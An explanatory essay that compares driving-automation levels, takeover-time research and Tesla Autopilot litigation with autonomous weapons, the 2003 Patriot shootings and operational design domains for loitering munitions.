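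A jury has also considered how to divide the blame for a crash. In April 2019 George McGee was driving a Tesla Model S on Autopilot in Key Largo, Florida, when he dropped his phone and bent down to look for it. The car ran through a junction at about 62 mph and hit a parked vehicle. Two people were standing beside it; Naibel Benavides Leon was killed and Dillon Angulo was badly injured. According to Bloomberg Law's *Tesla Must Pay $243 Million Over Fatal Autopilot Crash* (2025), Tesla argued that the driver was entirely at fault.

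In August 2025 the jury found Tesla 33% responsible and ordered it to pay $243 million, including $200 million in punitive damages. The trial judge upheld the verdict in February 2026, according to Claims Journal's *Judge Upholds $243M Verdict Against Tesla Over Fatal Autopilot Crash* (2026).

Tesla has appealed. According to the U.S. Chamber of Commerce's *Benavides v. Tesla, Inc* (2026), the case is pending, and the Chamber urged the court in a brief of 9 July to reject any duty to adopt safety features that are not standard in the industry. Electrek's *Florida AG asks court to erase Tesla’s $243M Autopilot crash verdict* reports that the attorneys general of Florida, Alabama and Georgia want the court to overturn the verdict or at least cut the punitive damages. If the verdict stands, a manufacturer can share the blame for a crash even when the driver plainly neglected a duty spelled out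 in the manual.

California regulators accused Tesla of misleading buyers into thinking that cars with Autopilot and Full Self-Driving, its more advanced Level 2 system, could drive themselves. Tesla replied that the state had implicitly approved the Autopilot name by not objecting for years, as Storyfa's *Tesla Autopilot Was Uniquely Risky—and May Still Be* recounts. In December 2025 the state adopted an administrative judge's finding that the marketing was deceptive, and it threatened to suspend Tesla's sales. Tesla then stopped using "Autopilot" to market its cars in California, and by February 2026 it had avoided the suspension.

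### Are the levels themselves at fault?

Tesla, not SAE International, chose the name "Autopilot", but some critics think the levels contribute to the problem. Philip Koopman, an automated-vehicle safety engineer at Carnegie Mellon University, objects that J3016 lets a manufacturer call a feature Level 2 even if nothing checks that the driver is watching, and that a company can avoid rules on testing automated vehicles by declaring an ambitious prototype to be Level 2. He would prefer a few modes with plain names that make clear what people in the car have to do.

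Erik Stayton and Jack Stilgoe, who study technology and society, make a broader criticism in *It's Time to Rethink Levels of Automation for Self-Driving Vehicles* (2020). They argue that a numbered scale makes full autonomy seem like the natural end point of automation, and that it draws attention to the driver and the machine and away from the roads, other people and infrastructure the machine depends on.

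SAE International defends J3016 by saying that it only describes features and does not rank them or prescribe how to make them safe. CleanTechnica's *SAE Clarifies Autonomous Driving Levels* adds that the document is meant for people in the industry, and that the current edition calls Levels 1 and 2 "driver support" to keep people from thinking that such cars drive themselves.

The defence answers the charge that J3016 is wrong, but it doesn't help much with how people use the standard. A scale from 0 to 5 looks like a score regardless of the standard's caveats. A description need not contain safety requirements, but somebody has to write them. The regulator demanded better checks on drivers using Autopilot eight years after Tesla released the system.

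### The same mistakes with weapons

People take a label as assurance that a system is competent. An official choosing between a "Level 2" and a "Level 4" loitering munition could easily assume that the second was better at telling a tank from a bus. The number would mean only that nobody has to watch the second one. The word "autonomous" has a similar effect. Conn (2016), in *The Problem of Defining Autonomous Weapons*, observes that it makes the public think of the Terminator, while the Pentagon's definition is deceptively simple.

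Users ignore limits that nobody enforces. Tesla's guidance warned against using Autopilot on slippery roads, but the car allowed it, and NHTSA counted 145 crashes in which cars ran off slippery roads. Suppose the manual for a radar-hunting munition prohibits its use near civilian airports, but the launch software accepts any coordinates. A crew under fire has a much stronger reason to break that rule than a commuter has to use Autopilot on a wet road. The software needs to enforce the limit as well as the manual stating it, although building it in raises other difficulties.

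Enforcement can also fail by measuring the wrong thing, as Tesla's steering sensor did. If a weapon requires its operator to confirm each target, the confirmation shows only that someone pressed a button. In *Autonomous Weapons 101 + Dario v Hegseth*, the interviewer, Jordan Schneider, describes how an AI coding assistant kept asking him for permission to act. He approved so many requests that he looked up how to turn them off. He said it had been fine so far, and a Level 2 driver would have the same experience on most days.

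Companies can benefit from ambiguous labels. Tesla could use the name "Autopilot" in its advertising to suggest that the car could do a lot, then cite the manual in court to show that buyers had been told they were responsible for everything it did. A drone maker can benefit in the same way if customers and journalists call its product autonomous while its lawyers classify it as semi-autonomous because a person picks the target. Armed forces can benefit too, since "human supervised" sounds reassuring whether the supervisor has ten minutes to stop an attack or half a second.

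### "Fully autonomous weapons"

A dispute over wording became public in February 2026, when the Pentagon pressed Anthropic, which makes the AI model Claude, to accept "any lawful use" of its technology. Anthropic insisted on exceptions for mass surveillance of Americans and fully autonomous weapons. Its chief executive, Dario Amodei (2026), defined the latter in *Statement from Dario Amodei on our discussions with the Department of War* as weapons that "take humans out of the loop entirely and automate selecting and engaging targets". He said that they might one day be critical to national defence, but that today's most advanced AI was not reliable enough to power them. He did support "partially autonomous" weapons like those in Ukraine.

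The Pentagon's term, "autonomous weapon system", is broader because it includes weapons that select and engage targets while an operator watches and can step in. It therefore covers the Phalanx gun, which is probably only partially autonomous in Amodei's terms because a sailor is watching it.

Harpy is harder to place, because the only human involved is the officer who chooses its search area and launches it. If that officer counts as in the loop, almost no weapon is fully autonomous, because somebody always launches it. If the officer doesn't count, Anthropic's phrase covers a munition that has existed for decades.

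Michael Horowitz, who oversaw the office that rewrote the Pentagon's directive, told Schneider that he had no problem with Anthropic's position but disliked its phrase because, in his words, "nobody knows what they mean". He agreed that large language models, the kind of AI behind Claude, were not ready for autonomous weapons, and said that the Pentagon was not using them that way or talking about doing so. If he is right, Anthropic and the Pentagon had a public dispute over a use that neither was planning.

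*AI companies and the 99% lethal autonomous weapons myth* argues that there is often no practical difference between a fully autonomous weapon and one that is 99% autonomous, although the legal difference may be very large. If a rule banned only "fully" autonomous weapons, a developer could comply by adding a human step that changes almost nothing.

OpenAI's agreement with the Pentagon, announced hours after the break with Anthropic, has the opposite problem. It promises "No use of OpenAI technology to direct autonomous weapons systems." That would rule out even a supervised defensive gun under the Pentagon's definition, but might rule out very little under a narrower one. Transformer's *What you need to know about autonomous weapons* calls OpenAI's red lines thin and notes that no one can agree on a definition.

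But clearer terms might not have saved Anthropic's contract. "Any lawful use" leaves the limits to the law and the government's reading of it, whereas Anthropic wanted its own limits in the contract. The two sides could have agreed on every definition and still disagreed about who should set the limits. Human Rights Watch's *US Military’s Dangerous Slide Toward Fully Autonomous Killing* (2026) traces the dispute to different ideas of "responsible AI", and Schneider suspects that surveillance was the real obstacle.

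The Pentagon designated Anthropic a supply-chain risk in March under two laws. A federal judge in San Francisco struck down one designation in August, finding that the government had unlawfully retaliated against the company for its views. On 25 September an appeals court in Washington upheld the other by two votes to one (Defense News, *US appeals court upholds Pentagon’s blacklisting of Anthropic*, 2026). The majority accepted the government's concern that "overly constrained AI models" might shut down during an operation. On 13 October Anthropic asked the full court to rehear the case, and Morse's *The D.C. Circuit Curbed Pro-executive Panels Before. Is Anthropic’s Case Next?* (2026) predicted on 20 November that it probably would.

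### Soldiers are not car buyers

A Tesla owner can switch on Autopilot without any training. Soldiers train on their weapons, follow written procedures and answer to superiors who can punish misuse. Horowitz adds that they have a strong incentive to understand a weapon's limits, because their lives may depend on it. An army, unlike a carmaker's customers, can also forbid the word "autopilot" in its manuals. The survey figures are therefore a poor guide to how many weapon operators would misunderstand a label.

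Training does not remove the problem, though. In its 2019 research, IIHS gave half of 80 volunteers a short lesson on the symbols on a Mercedes-Benz dashboard, then showed the whole group videos of the dashboard. Many of the trained volunteers could tell when the car had stopped keeping itself in lane, which most of the others could not. But even the trained volunteers often couldn't explain why. A weapon's operator needs to know why a function has stopped to predict where the weapon will fail next. Military training is much longer than a dashboard lesson, so the study is only a warning about what that training has to cover.

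Labels also reach people who never train on the weapon. Ministers approve purchases, legislators write restrictions and senior commanders decide where to send a system, often based on a short description. Horowitz worries most about senior decision-makers who know little about AI and trust it too much, because the procedures and training that restrain soldiers in the field do not necessarily apply to them. They are in much the same position as the drivers in the 2019 survey, who had to judge a system by its name alone.

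## Can a human take over when the system asks?

The main weakness of Level 2 is that people are poor at watching a machine that rarely makes mistakes. A Level 3 car instead lets the driver look away until it issues a takeover request. A weapon could work similarly, searching for targets by itself and alerting an operator when it nears the edge of its operational design domain. This works only if the machine detects its own limits in time and the person can take over a task they haven't been following.

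SAE International also expects users to respond to an obvious failure even if the system has not asked them to take over. If a tyre bursts in stop-and-go traffic, for example, the user should feel the car pull to one side and steer it on to the shoulder. The user need not notice that the glass has fallen out of a wing mirror, because the system can drive without it.

### What a takeover involves

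Suppose a driver is reading on a tablet at 120 km/h when an alarm sounds. The driver has to notice it, look up, and work out where the car is and what the surrounding traffic is doing, and then why the alarm sounded. The cause could be a crash ahead, a faulty sensor or missing lane markings, and each calls for a different response. The driver then has to decide whether to brake, steer or hold the lane, put hands and feet on the controls, and act.

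These stages overlap, and a driver's hands can be on the wheel before the driver understands what is happening. *Towards Safe and Comfortable Vehicle Control Transitions* (Liang, Calvert and van Lint, 2026), a review of 100 articles, notes that the time people need to get physically ready hardly changes between scenarios. Experiments usually measure "takeover time", which runs from the alert to the first deliberate movement of the wheel or brake, so a driver who quickly does the wrong thing still has a short takeover time.

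### How long drivers take

In *Take over!* (2013), Gold, Damböck and colleagues tested 32 BMW employees in a driving simulator. The car drove itself at 120 km/h on a three-lane motorway while the drivers did a visual search task on a screen. The researchers had told them the automation was flawless and needed no monitoring. After about 14 minutes, the vehicle in front swerved aside, revealing a crash that blocked the lane, and the takeover alarm sounded at the same moment. Half the drivers had five seconds before they would hit the wreck, and half had seven. A separate group drove the same road manually, without an alarm.

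Drivers began to brake after 2.1 seconds on average when given five seconds' warning, and after 3.1 seconds when given seven. Roughly half of the extra two seconds went on deciding and half on the manoeuvre. Three of the drivers with the shorter warning unnecessarily stopped dead or swerved on to the hard shoulder. In both groups, only a minority looked over their shoulder before changing lane, so a car in the blind spot could have caused a second crash.

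More worryingly, even with seven seconds to take over, drivers who had been using the automation braked and swerved about three times as hard as those who had been driving all along. The final analysis included only 28 drivers who had used the automation and 13 who had not, and most were young. But the result suggests that two more seconds don't make up for having been disengaged from driving.

Those drivers were in a hurry, but Eriksson and Stanton (2017), in *Take-over time in highly automated vehicles*, studied routine handovers, such as a planned exit from a motorway. Their 26 drivers either read a newspaper or monitored the system. When it prompted them, they took between 1.9 and 25.7 seconds to take back control, according to Eureka's *Takeover time in driverless cars crucial to safety*. At the simulated 70 mph, a car travels half a mile in 25.7 seconds.

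Nobody was about to crash, so the slowest drivers may have taken their time, and the upper figure does not show how long they would need in an emergency. The experiment does show how much people differ. Drivers who were reading were slower than those who were monitoring, and their times varied more. The University of Southampton's *‘Takeover time’ in driverless cars crucial to safety* (2017) advises designers to plan for the whole range instead of the average.

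The best-known average takeover time comes from *Determinants of take-over time from automated driving* (Zhang, de Winter and colleagues, 2019), which combined 129 studies with 4,556 participants. Only five of the studies used a real car. The mean across 520 experimental conditions was 2.72 seconds, but the means for individual conditions ranged from 0.69 to 19.79 seconds. The longest came from an experiment that gave drivers a 60-second countdown.

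By comparing conditions within the same study, Zhang and colleagues could estimate what slows people down or speeds them up:

| Condition | Average change in takeover time |
|---|---|
| Holding a device, such as a phone | 1.3 seconds slower |
| Having closed eyes before the request | 1.2 seconds slower |
| Taking over for the second time, compared with the first | 1.0 second faster |
| Hearing or feeling the alert instead of only seeing it | 1.4 seconds faster |

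The figures for closed eyes and for types of alert rest on five or fewer studies each. The effect of practice helps armed forces, which can rehearse takeovers far more often than car owners do. But takeover times varied most between drivers in the conditions where the average was slow, so a designer who allows for the average driver leaves out the most people in situations that are already difficult.

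Liang and colleagues found recommendations for how much warning to give drivers that ranged from 5 to 15 seconds. On average, the recommended warning left six seconds to spare after the driver had taken over, more than twice the takeover time. They add that seven seconds, a common choice in experiments, may be too short for most drivers in real conditions. But drivers may dismiss a very long warning as a false alarm. They propose that the car predict how long a particular driver will need and add a margin.

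Researchers still give drivers very different amounts of warning. *Highly automated driving*, a simulator study from December 2025, gave them eight seconds, and *Impact of SA-related visual characteristics on driver takeover reaction time*, from August 2026, gave them five. For people who might be asleep in a reclined seat, *The arousal paradox in critical task performance in automated driving* used a 30-second countdown, after which the car stopped.

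Real cars can give drivers far less warning. In road tests that *Research on Takeover Safety of Intelligent Vehicles Based on Accident Scenarios* reported in September 2025, two cars alerted the driver only about half a second before the car left its lane. That is less than the shortest average takeover time that Zhang and colleagues collected for any condition, so a driver who relied on the alert would almost certainly have been too late.

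### Drivers who watched and still crashed

A person who keeps watching the road may still fail to act when the automation does not. *Automation Expectation Mismatch* (Victor et al., 2018) reports a track test of 106 drivers using automation that was highly reliable but not perfect. After half an hour, the vehicle ahead moved out of the lane to reveal a stationary car or a rubbish bag. Reminders had kept the drivers' eyes on the road and their hands on the wheel, and the researchers had told some of them what the system could not do. Even so, 21 of 76 drivers crashed while looking straight at the object.

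These drivers completed the early stages of a takeover but failed at a later one. They saw the object but did not understand that they needed to act, because they expected the car to deal with it. A military operator watching a loitering munition's video feed could make the same mistake, seeing a bus and waiting for the munition to turn away.

*Hazard perception in manual and hands-off Level 2 driving*, a simulator study from May 2026, found a milder version of the effect. When driving manually, most participants acted early, as a hazard developed. With hands-off Level 2 automation, participants reacted significantly later and came closer to a collision.

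### The ten-second rule and the retreat from Level 3

UN Regulation 157, published by the UN Economic Commission for Europe (UNECE), sets legal rules for how a driver takes over from a car that keeps its lane on motorways without supervision. When the car needs the driver to take over, it issues a "transition demand" and continues to drive. If the driver doesn't respond, the car begins a manoeuvre to stop itself, but no sooner than ten seconds after the demand started, unless there is a severe failure.

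Some of the drivers in Eriksson and Stanton's experiment would have missed that deadline. This is acceptable under the rule because the car can stop without them. The car must also handle sudden dangers itself. The UNECE requires the system to be able to stop behind a stationary vehicle or a blocked lane at any speed at which it may operate, so the car would have to respond to the crash scene in the 2013 experiment without relying on the driver. The regulation allows speeds up to 130 km/h, but a car may exceed 60 km/h only if it can change lanes during its own stopping manoeuvre, for example to reach the hard shoulder.

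So the law requires less of the human than the phrase "ready to take over" suggests. The machine must handle the urgent work, and the person has the slower task of resuming the trip.

Few people bought Level 3 systems. BMW introduced its Level 3 option in March 2024 for €6,000. It worked only on motorways with separated carriageways, at up to 60 km/h. heise online's *Autonomous Driving* reports that BMW dropped it from the revised 7 Series, due in April 2026, because of limited benefit to customers and a lack of demand. Mercedes-Benz raised the top speed of its Level 3 system, Drive Pilot, to 95 km/h, but later removed the system from the revised S-Class. Dnistran's *The Only 'Eyes-Off' Driving System For Personal Cars In America Is Dead* reported in January 2026 that Mercedes had "temporarily scrapped" it in the United States too. Stellantis, which owns Fiat, Peugeot and Jeep, abandoned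 its own programme in 2025, according to Carscoops.

BMW and Mercedes-Benz have moved from Level 3 to improved Level 2 systems. According to S&P Global Mobility (2026), BMW's new system lets drivers take their hands off the wheel at up to 130 km/h and costs a fraction of the old Level 3 option. Mercedes-Benz is taking the same approach with MB.Drive Assist Pro. electrive's *Following Mercedes, BMW also abandons Level 3 automated driving* (2026) attributes the move away from Level 3 to expensive technology that drivers could use in only a few situations.

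This evidence concerns price and usefulness, and it doesn't show that Level 3 drivers failed to take over. But the risk of a bad handover is connected to the poor sales. BMW limited its system to slow motorway traffic, where a bad handover does the least harm, and a feature with such a narrow domain was hard to sell. Drivers who switch to the new systems will have to watch the road again.

### Advice from a distance

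Driverless taxis have nobody in the driver's seat to alert, so their operators employ remote staff. SAE International distinguishes remote driving, in which a person steers, brakes and accelerates from afar, from remote assistance, in which a person gives the car information or advice while the car continues to do all the driving. For example, if a taxi stops for an object in its lane, a remote assistant can look through its cameras, see that the object is an empty bag, and tell the car that it can proceed. If a taxi cannot find a way round unexpected roadworks, the assistant can draw a new path for it.

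Waymo says its remote staff answer requests from the car but do not steer it. This avoids most of the takeover problem, because the staff don't need to regain a sense of the car's speed or take hold of a wheel, and the car can usually wait if an answer takes a minute.

In *What Self-driving Car Operations Can Teach Us about Incorporating AI into Weapons* (2026), Mary Cummings, a former US Navy fighter pilot who now directs a robotics centre at George Mason University, argues that no company operates a truly self-driving car, because all of them depend on remote staff, some of whom may drive the car from a remote cockpit. J3016 supports this only in part, because a car can automate the whole driving task and still ask staff about a bag, as long as it doesn't need them to drive. But she is right that these seemingly independent cars rely on a good deal of human judgement.

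Remote assistance also works only when the car detects that it needs advice. In San Francisco in late 2023, a car with a human driver knocked a pedestrian into the path of a driverless car run by the company Cruise. The Cruise car braked but hit her, then pulled over to the kerb, dragging her about 20 feet underneath it. Cummings explains that the car had no sensors for detecting anything beneath it and that its software had lost track of her. It therefore moved without waiting for advice.

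### The Patriot shootings of 2003

The Patriot is an American air-defence system that tracks objects by radar, classifies them and fires missiles at those it identifies as threats. In automatic mode it fires unless the operator stops it, while in semi-automatic mode it fires only if the operator approves. During the invasion of Iraq in 2003, Patriot batteries engaged nine Iraqi ballistic missiles. They also shot down two friendly aircraft, killing the three people aboard.

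On 23 March a British Tornado was returning to its base in Kuwait when a Patriot battery classified it as an anti-radiation missile, a type that homes in on radars. The crew believed that the missile was coming for them and fired in self-defence. Both airmen died. The British board of inquiry, which published its findings in 2004, identified a chain of causes:

- The criteria for recognising such missiles were very broad. They covered types from all over the world, not just the threat that Iraq posed.
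- The Tornado's identification transponder, which should have marked it as friendly, had probably failed.
- The battery's communications equipment was still on its way from the United States, so the crew lacked the wider picture of the air that other units had.
- The Army had trained the crew to react quickly and trust the system, and had given them little practice in spotting false alarms.

The crew had about a minute to decide. The board thought that if the crew had waited, the system would probably have reclassified the aircraft as its flight path changed.

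The next day, a Patriot radar locked on to an American F-16. The pilot thought the signal came from an enemy missile site and fired at the radar, but nobody was hurt. On 2 April, a Patriot shot down a US Navy F/A-18 Hornet and killed its pilot, Lieutenant Nathan White. US Central Command concluded that the Patriot's operators had mistaken the Hornet for an Iraqi ballistic missile.

*Army of None* (2018), by former Pentagon official Paul Scharre, describes the second shooting. After the Tornado shooting, commanders had ordered crews to keep their launchers on standby. When a false missile track appeared, an officer ordered the launchers to be made ready, but did not order them to fire. The system was in automatic mode, so it fired as soon as the launchers were ready. The human safeguard worked only if everyone remembered which mode the system was in.

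The Defense Science Board, the Pentagon advisory body that rejected levels of autonomy in 2012, examined the Patriot's performance and published a summary in 2005. It found that the system's largely automatic operation suited a heavy missile attack, but the crews in Iraq did not face one. Coalition aircraft flew about 41,000 sorties past about 60 Patriot batteries. This created millions of chances to misidentify a friendly aircraft, so even a very small error rate was likely to lead to a death. The board recommended giving operators more involvement and control.

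John Hawley, a psychologist at the US Army Research Laboratory, had worked on the Patriot for decades when the Army asked him to study what had gone wrong with Patriot crews. In *Patriot Wars* (2017), he argues that automation changed the operators' job from controlling engagements to monitoring a machine, which people do badly. They sit through hours when nothing happens, then have seconds to judge a situation they have not been following.

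Hawley blames the Army for adding automation without considering what it left for people to do, and for drilling crews in set routines instead of teaching them when the system was likely to be wrong. He also doubts that requiring an operator's approval solves the problem. An operator who depends on the machine's classification and has no good way to question it will tend to approve whatever the machine recommends.

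Neither battery received anything like a takeover request. The system presented the Tornado as a threat, without flagging any doubt, so the crew had to discover the error themselves. This was harder for them than for a driver, who can look up from a tablet and see the road directly. The Patriot crew saw the sky through the same radar and software that had made the mistake. A working data link to headquarters would have given them a second source and might have saved the Tornado. The case leaves open the possibility that people can correct a fast weapon, but it shows that they need independent information as well as time.

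### How much time there is

| Situation | Time for a person to act | What the person can check |
|---|---|---|
| Gold and colleagues' simulator | 5 or 7 seconds before impact | The road |
| Car under UN Regulation 157 | At least 10 seconds before the car starts to stop itself | The road |
| Driverless taxi that has stopped for advice | As long as it can safely wait | Camera images |
| Phalanx gun against an incoming missile | A few seconds | Sensor displays |
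| Lock-on drone over its last 500 metres | Just over 20 seconds, or none if the link fails | A video feed |
| Patriot crew and the Tornado | About a minute | A radar display and voice radio |
| Loitering munition near a parked target, with a working link | Minutes, perhaps hours | Video and other intelligence |

A missile flying at the speed of sound covers its last 1.5 kilometres to a ship in under five seconds. An operator who responded to an alert as quickly as the average driver would have less than two seconds left to identify the object. A takeover request is useless at that range, so the ship's commander has to decide beforehand when to switch the gun on and what it may fire at.

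Cummings generalises from cases like this, arguing that weapons move too fast for meaningful human oversight and that human judgement should go into testing and certifying them beforehand. This is right for missile defence but less convincing for a munition that can circle for an hour. Speed is also only one of the things that can prevent a takeover, since the crew in the Tornado case had six times as long as the UN rule guarantees a driver.

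### Why a jammed drone has nobody to ask

A Level 3 car can alert its driver directly because the driver is sitting inside it, but a drone has to reach its operator over a radio link. The drone must send a picture, the operator must understand it, and a command must get back before the drone strikes. Jamming can break this exchange in either direction. The operator may lose the video needed to make a decision, or may see a school bus in the video but be unable to call off the strike because the command link has failed.

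The link is also most likely to fail as a drone approaches its target, when the operator needs it most, because armies place jammers around the things they want to protect. Hills and buildings block the signal too when a drone descends to attack near the ground. Even when the link works, transmitting a request may reveal the weapon's position to the enemy.

Guidance modules such as The Fourth Law's TFL-1 continue without the operator at the point when a Level 3 driving system would issue a takeover request. Designers can't use such a request as the safeguard for a weapon meant to work without a link to its operator, so they have to decide in advance what it will do on its own.

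The fibre-optic drones that both armies fly in Ukraine are a partial exception. They unreel a cable behind them that radio jamming can't affect, so the operator keeps a clear picture and full control until impact unless the cable snags or breaks. The cable also limits the drone's range. Losing contact is still sometimes a design choice, because an army that wants a human to be able to step in can pay for a better link instead of a more independent weapon.

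### When there is time to ask

Defenders of human review can fairly reply that many attacks leave time for it, since a target such as a bridge or an ammunition depot will still be there in ten minutes. If the communications link works, a munition could circle at a distance, send back images and wait for an answer, much as a driverless taxi waits for someone to identify a bag. The operator could compare the images with a map, ask a colleague or call a lawyer. The experiments on five-second warnings give no reason to think this would fail.

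The reply is sound but has two limits. The people near a depot can change after the operator approves a strike, so the approval can be out of date before the munition arrives. The operator therefore has to keep watching or look again just before the strike, which is possible with Harop because its operator can abort until a few seconds before impact. The munition also sends a request only if its software detects that a case is doubtful. If the software classifies a bus as a missile launcher with high confidence, it will send no request, however much time there is.

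A more basic difficulty is that takeover requests work best in the attacks where an autonomous weapon is least necessary. If an operator has the time and the communications link to review doubtful targets, the operator may also have time to select every target. The weapon would then be semi-autonomous, and it would not need to request a takeover at the edge of its domain because a person would already have made the decision.

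The remaining benefit is a saving in labour, since one operator could supervise many munitions and examine only the cases they refer. Taxi companies have the same incentive to share remote staff between cars. But if 20 munitions each referred one target an hour and a proper review took three minutes, reviews would fill all of one operator's time. Whenever two requests arrived together, one munition would have to wait. Waiting is a bigger problem for a munition in the air than for a taxi stopped at the kerb, because the munition keeps burning fuel.

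## What would an operational design domain for a weapon contain?

If nobody can intervene during an attack, people have to set the attack's limits before launch. An operational design domain would put those limits in writing. It could consist of true-or-false statements like those Shakeri wrote for a car.

Suppose that engineers are writing a domain for an invented loitering munition, which hunts armoured vehicles with a thermal camera. Their list might look like this:

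| Attribute | Example of a limit | Counterpart for a car |
|---|---|---|
| Duration | No attack after 30 minutes of searching | None, although a car's domain may limit the time of day |
| Area | Inside a marked box, 6 km by 5 km | Geographic zone |
| Target types | Tracked armoured vehicles with a hot engine | None |
| Number of engagements | One per munition, three per mission | None |
| Civilians | No occupied buildings or civilian traffic in the box | Pedestrians present or absent |
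| Terrain | Open farmland | Type of road |
| Weather and light | No fog or rain, and not within an hour of sunrise or sunset | Weather and light |
| Communications | No link to the operator needed | Quality of communications |
| Countermeasures | Radio jamming, but not false GPS signals | None |

Five of the nine attributes have a counterpart in a car's domain. The other four are new because a car has no targets, can usually keep driving as long as it does so safely, and seldom meets anyone trying to defeat it.

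### Limits a weapon can and cannot check

Duration is the easiest limit to enforce, since any munition can carry a clock. It limits how much ground the munition can search and how old the commander's information can get. A road that was empty at launch may be full of people fleeing an hour later. The limit has to specify when the clock starts. If a 30-minute limit ran from launch, a munition that took 20 minutes to reach its area would have only 10 left, and its users would soon ask for a longer limit.

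An area limit is only as reliable as the munition's navigation. When jamming cuts off GPS, the munition needs another way to find its position, such as comparing the ground below with stored images. If its position estimate is wrong by 300 metres, it may attack something 300 metres outside the permitted area without its software registering a breach. The commander therefore has to set the boundary well inside the area where an attack would be acceptable, with a further margin for the blast.

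A single loitering munition can attack only once, but the number of engagements is harder to control in a group. Ten munitions can destroy ten wrong vehicles. To stop after three attacks in total, they would have to exchange radio messages, which an enemy can jam. A commander who wants a firm limit of three attacks may therefore have to launch only three munitions.

The presence of civilians is the attribute that matters most under the law of war and the hardest for a weapon to monitor. A car's cameras can detect pedestrians, but the seeker on Harpy, a munition that homes in on radar signals, cannot detect a family living beside the radar. A thermal camera can show that people are present, but not whether they are soldiers. People therefore have to check for civilians before launch with whatever surveillance they have, and a short time limit keeps that check from going out of date.

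Terrain affects both the search and the flight. Woods hide vehicles and the people near them, and a building can stand between a munition and its target. Time of day affects even a thermal camera, because around sunrise and sunset vehicles and the ground beneath them can reach similar temperatures, which reduces the contrast in the picture.

The communications entry must specify whether the weapon needs a link to its operator. If it does, the weapon leaves its domain when it loses the link. If it doesn't, nobody can recall it, so the other limits must be tight enough to make that acceptable. The countermeasures entry is the least certain because engineers can list the jamming they prepared for, but the enemy decides what to use.

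### What "tank" means to a sensor

Target types need the most care, because the word in an order differs from the pattern in the software. Article 36, a British organisation that works to prevent harm from weapons, calls this pattern a "target profile". An officer who orders an attack on enemy tanks means vehicles that belong to the other side and can still fight, not burnt-out wrecks or tanks whose crews have climbed out to surrender. A human gunner would understand this without being told.

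A sensor provides only measurements. The simplest anti-vehicle mines respond to weight, so a bus or a loaded tractor can set one off as readily as a tank. The thermal camera in the example might be set to detect an object about seven metres long with a hot engine at the back. Some bulldozers would fit that description, while a tank that had stood all night with its engine off might not. Heat and shape also don't show who owns a vehicle. Russia and Ukraine both use the Soviet-designed T-72, so even a perfect T-72 detector launched by either army would also detect that army's own tanks.

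The Phalanx gun has the same limitation. Schraagen, in *Bounded Autonomy*, notes that the gun will also destroy a friendly object that matches its settings. The profile is crude, but navies can accept it because, where the gun operates, few friendly objects fly straight at a warship at the speed of a missile.

A weapon can therefore attack the wrong thing even when its software makes no error, for example when a bulldozer fits its target profile. Better software would help prevent misidentifications, such as mistaking a bus for an armoured vehicle, but it would also find that bulldozer more reliably. Preventing an attack on the bulldozer takes a narrower profile or an area with no bulldozers.

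Narrowing the target profile can also exclude real targets. If engineers add a gun barrel to the profile, the munition won't attack bulldozers, but it will also fail to recognize a tank whose barrel is behind a branch. An army short of munitions may accept that. An army under attack by a column of tanks will want the broader profile, which puts the people who live nearby at greater risk.

### How farming adapted the concept

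Makers of farm machinery have already had to describe a domain for vehicles whose main purpose isn't driving. A combine harvester drives in order to harvest, and its path and speed depend on the crop. *Toward an Agricultural Operational Design Domain* (Felske, Redenius and colleagues, 2025) proposes a framework for such machines that rates the automation of their driving and of their work on separate scales. The international safety standard for automated farm machinery, ISO 18497, was deliberately written without the SAE levels. Two scales would also suit armed drones, because the existing drone levels grade only the flying.

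Felske and colleagues base their description of the surroundings on a six-layer model that PEGASUS, a German research project, developed for testing automated cars. The layers are the shape of the road, infrastructure, temporary changes such as roadworks, moving objects, environmental conditions and digital information. They add a seventh layer for the farm work. A weapon's domain would need a similar layer for searching and attacking, specifying the target types and the number of engagements.

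They also propose testing the description before anyone relies on it. Engineers derive scenarios from the layers, compare them with the written domain and revise it until the two agree. For the example munition, one scenario might be a farmer crossing the box on a tracked tractor at noon. The limits on time, light and place would all permit an attack, and the tractor might also fit the target profile. Only the statement about civilian traffic would then rule out the attack. Because the munition cannot check that statement, the engineers would learn that the farmer's safety depends entirely on what somebody saw before launch.

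Mining companies, through their Earth Moving Equipment Safety Round Table, set requirements for collision-avoidance systems by naming unwanted events, such as a truck hitting a person. They then describe the conditions in which the system has to prevent each event, including dust, poor light, and the truck reversing or starting up. These conditions differ between mines, as they would between battlefields.

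OpenODD, a machine-readable format for defining operational design domains from the standards body ASAM, lets engineers choose how a domain treats conditions that its text does not mention. A *permissive* definition includes them, and a *restrictive* definition excludes them. If the engineers forgot about snow, a permissive domain would allow the munition to attack in snow and a restrictive one would not.

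Restrictive definitions are safer for weapons because they exclude the cases nobody thought about. But they take more work to write, and a commander may find that a mission is outside the domain only because nobody listed a harmless condition. OpenODD lets engineers set the rule separately for each attribute. They could make target types and terrain restrictive and leave attributes such as air pressure permissive.

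Armed forces already use parts of the concept, although documents about weapons seldom use the term. Felske and colleagues point to AMSP-06, a NATO standard for predicting whether a ground vehicle can cross terrain. It uses soil, slope, weather and obstacles to estimate the probability of getting through, rather than giving a yes or no. They consider this an implicit treatment of the operational design domain. But the standard covers only movement, so it would be as useful for an ambulance as for an armed robot, and it lacks the parts that would limit an attack.

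### Bounded autonomy

NATO's definition of autonomy comes closer to the idea, describing a system that works "within parameters established by programming". Schraagen, a human-factors researcher, argues that every real weapon works this way. He calls this "bounded autonomy", after the economist Herbert Simon's "bounded rationality". Simon held that people cannot work out the best choice in a complicated world, so they reason sensibly about a simplified model of it. Schraagen thinks a machine likewise acts independently only within a simplified model of its surroundings.

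Schraagen starts from the engineer David Kaber's definition, under which an autonomous agent must survive in its environment, perform without help, and set its own goals. No current weapon meets this definition. Schraagen relaxes all three requirements. A boundedly autonomous weapon works for a limited time in limited conditions, depends on parameters that people set beforehand, and pursues a goal that people gave it.

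He then separates "platform autonomy", a weapon's ability to select and engage targets by itself, from "mission autonomy", which covers what it should do and within what constraints. Humans, often hundreds of them, set those tasks and constraints through design, testing, legal review and planning. He also distinguishes two meanings of "target selection". A loitering munition selects an object in flight, but programmers selected the type of object long before. He concludes that loitering munitions are under human control and differ only in degree from guided missiles.

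This is a good argument for paying attention to the bounds, but it gives little reason to feel reassured by them. People also chose the settings of a naval mine that stays live for years, and by Schraagen's reasoning the mine would be under human control throughout. The amount of control depends on how tight the bounds are and whether the people who set them could foresee what would be inside. For example, a programmer who specifies "radar" as the target has not considered the particular radar that stands beside a hospital.

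### Who writes the limits

Three parties would write a weapon's limits. The designer states the conditions it was designed for. A reviewing authority, usually part of the defence ministry or the armed forces, approves some or all of those conditions. The commander then sets limits for a single mission. The Pentagon's directive applies to all of this work, since it covers design, testing, fielding and employment.

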